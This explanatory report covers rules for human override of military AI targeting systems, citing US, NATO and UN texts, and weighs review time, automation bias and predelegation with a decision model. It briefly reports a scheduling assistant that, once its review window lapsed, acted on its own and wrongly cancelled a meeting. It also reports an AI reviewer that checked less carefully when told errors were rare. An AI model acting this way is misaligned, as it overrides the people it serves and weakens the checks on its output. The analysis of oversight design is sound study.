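# Wargames and the rules for human override of military AI under time pressure

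## Override rules, wargames and the problem of time

Armed forces increasingly use AI systems that detect targets, recommend attacks and in some cases carry them out. Most governments that field these systems promise that people will stay in charge. Override rules put that promise into practice by setting out when a person must or may stop, change or approve what an AI system proposes or does, and what happens if nobody answers in time. One way to test these rules before a crew has to rely on them is a wargame, a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and face the consequences within the game.

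Take a frigate on air-defence watch, with invented but plausible figures. Its radar picks up an object 20 kilometres away, flying low towards the ship at 300 metres a second. The ship's software needs 12 seconds to track the object and mark it as hostile, and then proposes to fire an interceptor missile. The crew wants to destroy the object at least 5 kilometres out, and the interceptor needs 8 seconds to fly that far. Since the object will cross the 5-kilometre line 50 seconds after detection, the officer on watch has 30 seconds to accept or refuse. In general:

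review time = (detection distance − intercept distance) ÷ speed − time to classify − interceptor's flight time

If the radar finds the same object at 14 kilometres, the officer has 10 seconds to decide whether to fire. At 11 kilometres the officer has no time, so a navy that has promised human approval of every shot can keep that promise only by not firing.

An override rule for this ship has five parts. The first is the trigger, the condition that calls for a person. It might cover every object marked hostile, only those near an airliner route, or only those about which the software is less than 95 per cent confident. The level of risk, doubt or stakes at which review becomes compulsory is called the intervention threshold. The second part is who decides, whether the watch officer or the captain, and whether a superior has authorised that person in advance to act under stated conditions,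 which is called predelegation. The third is the review time, the seconds or minutes the person has to examine a recommendation before the system carries it out or lets it lapse. The fourth is the information shown, which might be only a label or might include the object's height, its radio identification signal and the grounds for the label. The fifth is the default on expiry, which is what the system does when the review time runs out, usually either hold or proceed.

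These parts conflict with one another. More information takes longer to read. A lower threshold sends more cases to the same officer, so if three objects arrive together, an officer with 30 seconds has only 10 for each. A rule that does not specify one of these parts still has a setting for it in practice, because the software will do something when time runs out, whether or not anyone in authority chose what.

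### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion classifies weapons by the role a person plays in their operation. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop can watch and stop actions. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in individual actions, although somebody has still switched the system on and set its limits.

Much of the difference between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop is what happens when the review time runs out. Suppose the frigate's officer is distracted and does nothing for 30 seconds. The interceptor stays in its tube if the rule requires approval, but launches if the rule only allows a veto. When the review time is too short for anyone to read the screen, a human on the loop has little more influence over the shot than a human out of it.

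Many of the AI systems now in military use are decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons themselves. They analyse data and suggest targets or courses of action (planned sequences of military steps), which a person may accept or reject. This design keeps a human in the loop, but its value depends on what the human does with the suggestions.

People deciding whether to override a machine can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and psychologists divide the resulting errors into two kinds. An officer who shoots down an airliner because the screen marked it hostile makes a commission error, which means following wrong machine advice. An officer who misses a real missile because the software raised no alert makes an omission error. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is good enough to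 follow, as when an officer refuses a correct warning and the missile hits the ship.

A rule such as "Review every object marked hostile" guards only against commission errors, because the officer never reviews objects that the software fails to mark. Guarding against omission errors requires a trigger that does not depend on the machine's alerts, such as a periodic check of unmarked tracks. Training officers to distrust the screen may replace automation bias with aversion to automation.

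### What the official texts require

The governing American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Xiaodon Liang notes in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version by the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), pointed out that Pentagon policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text does not use it either.

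The directive instead defines weapon systems by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention. An operator-supervised system is formally a kind of autonomous weapon, but in practice it falls between the two. It lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

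These classes do not correspond closely to the time a person has to intervene. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. If an operator chose the target, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American definition, which expressly allows terminal guidance. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers those 500 metres in 18 seconds, and nobody can call it off during that time if jamming has cut the radio link.

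The directive covers the five parts of an override rule unevenly. It is fairly detailed on information, requiring that the interface be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and make clear which actions fall to the person and which to the machine. It also contains a partial default, since a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". That amounts to "hold", but it applies to an engagement that has strayed from the plan. When an operator simply doesn't respond, the default for an operator-supervised weapon is "proceed", because the weapon needs no input after activation.

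The directive gives no figure for time. Its definition of an operator-supervised system comes closest, since a person who is to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs must be able to notice, decide and act before then. But the directive does not quantify unacceptable damage either. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it does not state any. Those thresholds would concern how well the machine performs and would not settle when a person has to step in.

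Weapons that give operators the least time for review also face the lightest approval procedure. An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive waives this requirement for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles and aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they select objects and not people as targets. The frigate's interceptor would fall under the waiver. A crew under missile attack may have no other defence, which is a good reason for the waiver, and such weapons must still pass testing and legal review. But nobody at the top of the department has to ask how many seconds the operator will have.

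It is not entirely clear whether the 2023 text is still in force. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. No new version has been publicly confirmed since, so the 2023 wording is the latest that anyone can quote with confidence. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but it does not specify how quickly that action must be taken.

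Congress may write some of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June 2026, would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory duty. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft specifies that this requires human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could in time supply the data needed to set a threshold. These requirements cover equipment and records but don't guarantee the operator enough time to decide, so a weapon that allowed only two seconds could still meet all of them.

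Meanwhile, American targeting doctrine is moving the other way. Bloomberg reporters saw an unpublished revision from April 2026. Their account, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes it as describing a shift from "human in the loop" systems to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the vocabulary above, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop, and so from a default of hold towards a default of proceed. The doctrine also raises the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine only if many decisions do not count as "critical", or if the official was not talking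 about the future the doctrine describes.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, published a survey that gives some evidence of how far general principles reach the people who build military AI. It covered officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because someone has to be watching a system for an operator to override it.

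America's allies use similar language. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them in its revised 2024 AI strategy. The most relevant to override is governability, which calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set on the system beforehand. Under the second reading, a weapon could comply without allowing any time for human review. Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* is a technical report that offers practical tools for developers and commanders but is not binding policy.

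The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, also covers disengaging and deactivating systems. It goes further than most such documents by naming automation bias as something training should reduce. None of these documents sets a review time or a numerical threshold for human intervention. None is a treaty, and a government can let one lapse without any formal step, so their standing in December 2026 is not certain.

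The only forum that might produce binding rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's key definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In Sari's reading, the word "capable" makes the definition very broad. Sensors and analytical software might count as parts of the weapon merely because they could feed an autonomous attack, and which parts count could change from one engagement to the next.

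The experts settled for less on human control than some had hoped. The draft they carried into 2026, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final report affirms that human control and judgment are necessary for complying with international law. But the organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, adds that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text, and that the final version dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An officer would want those properties in the information on the screen. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and judgment should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control",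 according to a United Nations transcript of the session.

In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that its legal nature remains open, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding one. Mother Jones counted nearly 100 countries that had pushed for binding rules quickly, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia objected. An international rule on review time is therefore unlikely before late 2028, and nothing in the experts' text so far suggests one.

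Such numbers may still exist. Directive 3000.09 requires the American services to write tactics, techniques and procedures for each weapon, and a crew's manual or a commander's rules of engagement could well state a review time and a default. Governments keep many of those documents secret. The public promises do not include the figures anyone would need to check whether a force is keeping them.

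### The software these rules now govern

The texts above developed around physical weapons, such as missile batteries and drones, but much of the pressure on human judgment now comes from software used earlier in the process. The leading American example is Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds and helps staffs find and process targets. Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a formal program of record in March 2026, which gives it a settled place in the budget, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes Maven as in effect the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect all its forces. The paper also stresses that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and does not plan missions, keep aircraft out of one another's way or direct thousands of drones in real time.

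In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. An agent is a program that carries out a series of tasks towards a goal with little prompting. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in a statement carried by NDTV that the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". If several agents each filter, rank and match targets before a person sees anything, that person's single approval covers many earlier choices that nobody reviewed. Militaries have already used AI-supported targeting heavily in Gaza and Iran.

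Directive 3000.09 may not fully cover such software. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and it mentions the cueing and ranking of targets only as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon widened to include any agent, including pure software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that the lethal decision has moved from the munition to the program that commands it, so a rule that covers only the munition misses that decision. Their proposal would close only part of the gap. Decision-support software that leaves the final click to a person would still fall outside the wider definition, even though automation bias can affect whether that person clicks.

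### Wargames and other exercises

The public texts don't specify the numbers, so somebody has to find them by trial. Military organisations have several ways of doing this. People often call all of them wargames, but they produce different kinds of evidence.

| Format | What happens | What it can measure | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Participants talk through a scenario, usually without a running clock | Gaps in a rule, and disputes over who has authority | How people behave under time pressure |
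| Wargame | Players decide, opponents respond, and the consequences carry over to the next move | How a rule changes strategy, delegation and escalation | Error rates, because few groups play and each game takes its own course |
| Command-post exercise | A real staff uses its real software and communications while a simulation stands in for the troops | Time from alert to decision, and where decisions queue | Causes, because many things change at once |
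| Controlled experiment | Researchers assign people at random to different conditions and give them the same task | The effect of one change, such as a shorter review time, on errors | The weight of command, and an enemy who adapts |

For the frigate, an afternoon's tabletop exercise might reveal that the captain and the watch officer each believe the other has the authority to refuse. It will not show whether 10 seconds are enough, because people sitting round a table are poor judges of what they would do in 10 seconds. A controlled experiment can test this by putting a few hundred people in front of the same screen, giving half of them 10 seconds and the other half 30, and counting the mistakes. The researchers need to know the right answers to count mistakes, so they use seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately put into the AI system's output to see whether anyone catches them. But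 the participants are often students or junior officers working alone, and their mistakes have no real consequences.

A wargame adds an opponent who can exploit the software's default. If the other side learns that the frigate's software proceeds by default, it can send decoys to draw fire or fly its missiles along an airliner route. It can respond to software that holds by default by sending more objects than one officer can review. A threshold that looked best against a fixed set of tracks may therefore do badly against a live player. Organisers can also seed errors in a wargame if the game has a clock and records who saw what and when. Many games have neither, so the official report relies on what players remember of their reasons.

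Allied forces have one more reason to play such games together. Suppose that three navies share a picture of the sky and each has promised "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" human control. One nation's ships hold when the review time expires, another's proceed, and the third's must call a national officer ashore. All three comply with their governments' published policies. The default action for an object then changes when it crosses from one navy's sector into another's, possibly with 10 seconds left, and testing any one navy alone would not reveal this.

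## When human review is worth its delay: a decision model

The geometry gives the frigate's officer 30 seconds to accept or refuse a shot, but using that time may not leave the ship better off. A review can stop a wrongful shot, but it can also stop a rightful one or delay it until the interceptor can no longer reach the missile. Decision theory can be used to weigh these effects by assigning each outcome a loss, multiplying that loss by the outcome's probability, and comparing the totals with and without review.

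Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test uses how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit of right ones, and how likely a failure is. The model below follows the same reasoning and adds the delay that review causes.

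### The threshold, step by step

Suppose the software recommends firing. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, for instance because the object is an airliner. A wrongful engagement costs F and a missed threat costs M, both in the same unit. If the system fires without review, only the wrong recommendations do damage:

cost without review = p·F

Now let an officer examine the recommendation for t seconds. The officer catches a wrong recommendation with probability c, so a share 1 − c of the wrongful shots still goes ahead. Review also does harm, all of it among the recommendations that were right. The officer wrongly vetoes a right one with probability v. If the officer approves it, the delay still lets the threat through with probability d. Either way the ship pays M:

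cost with review = p·(1 − c)·F + (1 − p)·[v + (1 − v)·d]·M

Review pays when it lowers the total, which happens when

p·c·F > (1 − p)·[v + (1 − v)·d]·M

The left side is the expected cost of the wrongful engagements that review prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of the threats it lets through. If h stands for the expression in square brackets, the two sides balance at

p* = h·M ÷ (c·F + h·M)

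An override rule built on this model would set its intervention threshold at p*.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad as a missed threat, so F = 10M. In 20 seconds the officer catches 60 per cent of wrong recommendations (c = 0.6), vetoes 10 per cent of right ones (v = 0.1), and loses 5 per cent of the approved shots to delay (d = 0.05). Then h = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and p* = 0.145 ÷ 6.145, or about 2.4 per cent. Review is worth its delay if more than about one recommendation in 42 is wrong.

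If having only 5 seconds for review lowers c to 0.2 and d to 0.01, the threshold rises to about 5.2 per cent. The quick review loses fewer shots to delay but catches only a third as many errors, so the software must err more than twice as often before the review is worth its delay. If the ship has 20 seconds to spare, the longer review is better at every value of p where either review is worth its delay.

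Automation bias lowers c. If an officer with 20 seconds catches only 30 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to 4.6 per cent. Algorithm aversion raises v. If the officer catches 60 per cent of errors but rejects 40 per cent of good recommendations, the threshold is 6.7 per cent. In this example, aversion does more damage than automation bias when p, the share of recommendations that are wrong, is below about 9 per cent, and less when p is higher. Researchers have begun to measure both tendencies in people given military target advice, as in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

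Both c and v change over the life of a system. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that users tend to overrate a new technology at first and underrate it later, as it improves. A crew might therefore set c too low at first and v too high later, and a threshold that suited the first year could be wrong by the fifth.

The formula compares review with firing unreviewed, but a crew can also hold fire, which has an expected loss of (1 − p)·M. With F = 10M, holding fire is better than firing unreviewed once p exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1 per cent. At some higher p, holding fire is also better than firing after review, because the officer still approves many of the wrong shots.

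| Illustrative review, F = 10M | Review beats firing unreviewed above | Holding fire beats review above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2.4% | 17.6% |
| 5 seconds | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| 20 seconds with automation bias | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| 20 seconds with aversion | 6.7% | 12.5% |

Human review is the best of the three choices only in the range between the two figures in each row. Haste, bias and aversion all narrow that range from both ends.

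The ratio of F to M matters at least as much as the officer's skill. If a government counts a wrongful engagement and a missed threat as equally bad (F = M), the threshold for the 20-second review is 19.5 per cent. At F = 100M, it is 0.24 per cent. Two allied ships with the same software and equally good officers could therefore need thresholds that differ by a factor of 80. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) separates prediction (filling in missing information) from judgment (deciding what the possible outcomes are worth). Machine learning can improve an estimate of p, but F and M are matters of judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay group them with the political preferences and moral values behind rules of engagement, where they expect AI to be of little help.

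### What another second buys

More review time raises the chance of catching an error, but each added second helps less than the one before. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If an error is present and takes κ seconds to find on average, the chance of finding it within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/κ). The illustrative values of c above fit this curve with κ at about 22 seconds. At that rate, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors in the first 20 seconds and only another 24 per cent in the next 20.

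*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, where the harm from waiting grows steadily, from a deadline, where waiting does almost no harm up to some moment and a great deal afterwards. The frigate faces something close to a deadline. It has 30 seconds available, so a 20-second review loses few shots, while a 35-second review loses nearly all of them.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes a medical program, Protos, that applied this kind of reasoning to its own calculations. Protos kept refining its estimate of a patient's condition until the expected benefit of more computing no longer exceeded the expected harm from delay. In a simulated emergency with a possible life-threatening respiratory problem, it stopped after 20 seconds. When Horvitz and Rutledge made the same problem less urgent, it ran for 40 seconds. Its threshold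 for treating the patient also rose during the wait, because late treatment would do less good. A naval equivalent would be an interceptor whose chance of a hit falls with every second, so a later shot is less likely to save the ship and justifies less risk to an airliner.

Reviewers' beliefs about p also affect how carefully they check. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts of business briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs, instead of none. The experiment involved no people, so it does not provide a value for c on a warship.

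Lijo concludes from the underlying model that it is safer to trust a machine too little than too much. That advice does not apply to the frigate, because excessive checking in Lijo's model wastes only the checker's time, whereas an officer who checks too long may lose the ship.

### Why test accuracy is not the chance of error

The share of "hostile" labels that are wrong, p, depends on how common hostile objects are as well as on the software's test results. If the software correctly marks 95 per cent of hostile objects (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of harmless ones (its specificity), p can still differ from 5 per cent.

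Suppose one object in ten is hostile. Out of 1,000 objects, the software labels 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones as hostile. Of these 140 labels, 45 are wrong, or about 32 per cent. With the same error rates, 5 per cent of the "hostile" labels would be wrong if half the objects were hostile, and 84 per cent would be wrong if one in a hundred were hostile.

The best rule changes with this figure, even if the machine stays the same. When p is 5 per cent, an attentive 20-second review is worth its delay, but a 5-second review narrowly falls short. When p is 32 per cent, holding fire is the better choice in every row of the table, so the crew needs more evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor, before firing makes sense. The proportion of hostile objects can change from one patrol to the next, and an opponent can change it deliberately with decoys.

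Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that a nuclear early-warning system's excellent average accuracy does not show that a particular alarm is true. Since one false alarm could start a nuclear war, people would have to check every alarm, which could use up the time that faster detection was supposed to save. Horowitz adds that such a system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because no large record of real ones exists. Without such a record, nobody could estimate p from experience.

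For more ordinary systems, experience can show whether the error rate is low enough, but slowly. Lijo's rule of thumb is that showing an error rate is below a threshold, with 95 per cent confidence, requires checking a number of cases equal to 3 divided by the threshold and finding no errors. For a threshold of 2.4 per cent, that means about 125 consecutive recommendations, all checked and all correct. They would also have to come from conditions like those the crew will face, including the proportion of hostile objects.

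A crew that stops reviewing an AI's decisions stops collecting evidence of whether the AI is right. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* for AI systems that answer questions and can pass some of them to a human expert. Only the cases passed to the expert reveal whether the AI was right, so a system that overestimates its accuracy early on may never receive the evidence to correct the estimate. Their algorithm uses the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far reasonably allows, which sends uncertain kinds of question to the expert until enough answers have come back. They assume that the expert is always right. On a warship that assumption would often fail, and the crew may not know for days what a shot hit.

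### When recommendations outrun the reviewers

So far we have assumed that the officer can give each recommendation full attention. If recommendations arrive every 10 seconds and each takes 20 seconds to review, an hour's recommendations require 7,200 seconds of review. The officer has only 3,600, so at most half can be reviewed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as an inequality in which the number of outputs multiplied by the review time per output must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Oversight becomes nominal if an organisation persistently exceeds the limit.

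The ship could add a second officer, raise the threshold or shorten the reviews. On the search curve above, reviewing every recommendation for 10 seconds would catch about 37 per cent of the errors, while reviewing a random half of the recommendations for 20 seconds would catch 30 per cent. But reviewing every recommendation would also expose twice as many correct ones to a mistaken veto, and the curve leaves out the seconds an officer needs to take in each new display. If the software can rank its recommendations by risk, it makes more sense to spend the time on the riskiest ones.

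Even half is optimistic, because objects arrive at irregular intervals. Bartolucci and Vivo's *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a standard queueing formula in which waiting times climb steeply as the reviewer approaches full capacity. Applied to 20-second reviews and random arrivals, it gives an average wait of 10 seconds when the officer is busy half the time and 90 seconds when the officer is busy 90 per cent of the time. The frigate has only 30 seconds, so any wait beyond 10 seconds leaves too little time for a 20-second review. The value of d has to include this wait as well as the review.

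Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how a rational reviewer would respond to a growing queue. Each minute spent on one case delays all the others, so the reviewer examines only the riskier cases and passes the rest unchecked. In one of their calculations, making risky cases more common raised the reviewer's threshold from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. Scrutiny fell just as errors became more frequent, even without automation bias. Their model describes office work, where unreviewed cases go through. A navy could hold such cases instead, but its order would have to say so. Otherwise, officers under pressure may raise the threshold on their own.

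Patent offices provide some evidence of this. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

The best threshold for review therefore rises with the backlog. Saketos and colleagues derive a rule that sends a case to the expert only if the expected loss from an AI error exceeds the loss from the review plus the loss from delaying later cases. A ship's crew might find a threshold that changes with the queue too complicated to follow under fire. Two fixed settings, one for a quiet watch and one for a mass attack, would provide part of the benefit.

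### Handing decisions back and forth

Engineers have studied these choices since the 1970s under the name supervisory control, in which a person oversees an automated process and can intervene. A scale from 1978 ranks ten levels of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, which corresponds to a human in the loop. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, which corresponds to a human on the loop.

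In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) argues against fixing one level of automation for all occasions, using aircraft take-off as an example. If an engine fails on the runway, the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alarm, decide whether to stop, and start braking. Above a critical speed, the aircraft can no longer stop safely and must take off. Inagaki's model includes false alarms, pilots who misread or hesitate, and the consequences of wrong or late decisions. Under this model, the pilot should have authority well below the critical speed. Close to it, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on circumstances. Inagaki and two colleagues found in experiments that shifting authority made decisions more accurate than better displays alone did.

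Deciding whether to veto also takes attention. Inagaki reports simulations of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant in which level 6 gave the shortest completion time, but level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator, gave the lightest mental workload. A crew facing many objects at once may prefer the lighter workload, but at level 7 it can't stop the computer's actions beforehand.

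Research on adjustable autonomy, meaning machines that vary how much they decide for themselves, deals more directly with what happens when the time for human review runs out. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings for researchers at the University of Southern California. An early version waited indefinitely for its user to answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. When the time ran out in one case, the assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

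Scerri and colleagues write such an arrangement as H(5)A, meaning that the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. It fails because a machine that refers cases to people when its confidence is low refers its hardest cases, and if nobody answers, those cases return to the machine. The same would happen on a frigate whose software fires when the officer doesn't respond. With F = 10M, the software should hold fire by default if a recommendation goes unanswered and p is above 9.1 per cent. Recommendations that trigger a review are more likely than most to be in that range.

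The improved assistants chose among whole sequences of steps, scoring each by the expected quality of the decision minus a penalty for the delay. One possible step was to gain time, for instance by postponing the meeting 15 minutes and asking again. Override rules for weapons can also usually offer more options than holding or proceeding. A frigate might turn away or launch decoys while the officer continues the review.

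A third line of research, learning to defer, trains the machine to choose which cases to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that the choice should depend on the person's weaknesses as well as the machine's confidence. In their example, a program is poor at recognising a melanoma without pigment, but the doctor is worse, so the program should keep the case. A trigger such as "review everything below 95 per cent confidence" ignores whether the officer would do any better.

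When an officer does better than the software, it is usually because the officer has information the software lacks. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), such information is how a person can beat even the best possible prediction from the machine's own data. On the frigate, it might be an airliner timetable or a voice on the radio. An officer who sees only the label "hostile" has little basis for catching an error, however long the review. People also tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats a person's accuracy as changing with the work already done, so a value of c from the first hour of a watch may not hold in the sixth.

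### For and against predelegation

If the geometry leaves almost no time, c is close to zero and review adds little except delay. With predelegation, the captain applies human judgment beforehand, deciding which objects the system may engage while there is time to consult a lawyer and study the air routes. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that one judgment can cover many cases when people can precisely define the conditions for an action.

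*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues more broadly that direct human control of every action sacrifices speed against an opponent who is also thinking and reacting. It proposes that people command the mission and delegate its execution to the lowest possible level, as officers already do with subordinates. A NATO workshop also recommended predelegation. There is support from aviation too. Inagaki quotes the researcher William Rouse, who observed that people who most need a machine's help have the least attention to spare for instructing it.

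The first objection is that war rarely allows precise conditions. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider automation risky where the goal is clear but the data are poor, such as when a weapon fires on civilians or friendly forces after a false identification. An opponent who learns the conditions can also exploit them, as with a known default. Finally, a mistake in the conditions recurs in every engagement until somebody notices it, whereas officers who review separately will not all make the same mistake.

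The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was an extreme form of predelegation. Horowitz writes that most accounts suggest Perimeter would pass authority to launch nuclear weapons to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. The accounts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. If they are broadly right, a false detection combined with a broken communications link could have transferred launch authority just as the destruction of Moscow would have.

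Whether review is worth its delay depends heavily on why time is short. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish scarcity inherent in the situation, such as a missile's flight time, from scarcity that commanders create by demanding faster decisions, which they say reportedly happened in Israel's selection of targets in Gaza. The case for predelegation is strong for a ship's last defence against missiles, because physics sets the time limit, the class of objects is narrow, and a miss may kill the crew. It is weak for a list of buildings to bomb, because a building stays where it is and is not an incoming threat, so d is close to zero. Setting d to zero in the 20-second example lowers the threshold to 1.6 per cent, and the reviewers could take much longer than 20 seconds and catch more errors. People and vehicles can move away during a review, but losing track of one seldom does as much harm as losing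 a ship.

Predelegation can also have limits. The captain might authorise fire for four hours, only at objects flying below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, only away from airliner routes, and for no more than four shots before an officer reviews the results. These limits would restrict the damage from a mistake without requiring anyone to decide in five seconds.

### Duties without a price

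Many people will object to the model's first step, setting F at ten times M, because it implies that enough missed threats could outweigh the wrongful killing of an airliner's passengers. On a common moral view, the navy may not kill innocent people to reduce the danger to its own sailors, however large the reduction. Horvitz and Rutledge measured the harm of delay in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. But in their medical cases, the same patient ran the risks of treatment and of delay, whereas the airliner's passengers would bear the risk of a decision that protects somebody else.

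The law of armed conflict also imposes duties that a commander cannot set aside, even when a calculation of benefits and harms favours doing so. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians, proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and precautions require feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians. Amoroso and colleagues argue that existing law already requires meaningful human control over decision-support systems. In their view, a force breaches all three duties if it knows that its software regularly marks the wrong people and still attacks after a token check.

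One reply is to treat such duties as fixed limits and apply the formula only to the options they allow. Scerri and colleagues' software assistants worked this way, letting users forbid or require an action whatever its expected value. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) gives a military version, a simulation in which a human and an AI system plan an operation together. In one run, the plan met the proportionality test for only 44 per cent of the planning window. This counted as a failure, so the planners had to delay, abort or plan again.

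The reply works well for duties that name a kind of act. "Never engage an object that broadcasts an airliner's signal without the captain's approval" requires no estimate of p and no weighing of F against M. The reply works less well for duties about risk. A ban on firing at anything that might be an airliner would ban all firing, because p is never zero. Somebody has to set a threshold for p, and any threshold implies a ratio of F to M. When the choice is between firing and holding, allowing fire only if p is below 1 per cent is equivalent to setting F at 99M.

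An order that leaves out the numbers still implies a judgment about them. If a ship's software fires by default at objects with a 5 per cent chance of being harmless, that default implies that F is less than 19M.

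## Experiments on individuals: too much trust and too little

The decision model depends on how often the officer on watch catches a wrong recommendation and how often the officer refuses a right one. Researchers can estimate both rates by giving people advice and recording whether they follow it, provided the researchers know which advice is wrong. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, many of them with pilots or doctors. Very few have used military tasks, and even fewer have used military personnel.

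The recent results appear to conflict. American cadets rarely followed an AI's bad advice, Israeli personnel trusted an AI less than they trusted human analysts, and Australian cadets made much the same choices with AI labels as without them. The results differ partly because the experiments counted different things as mistakes.

### Advice on a task that few people could do

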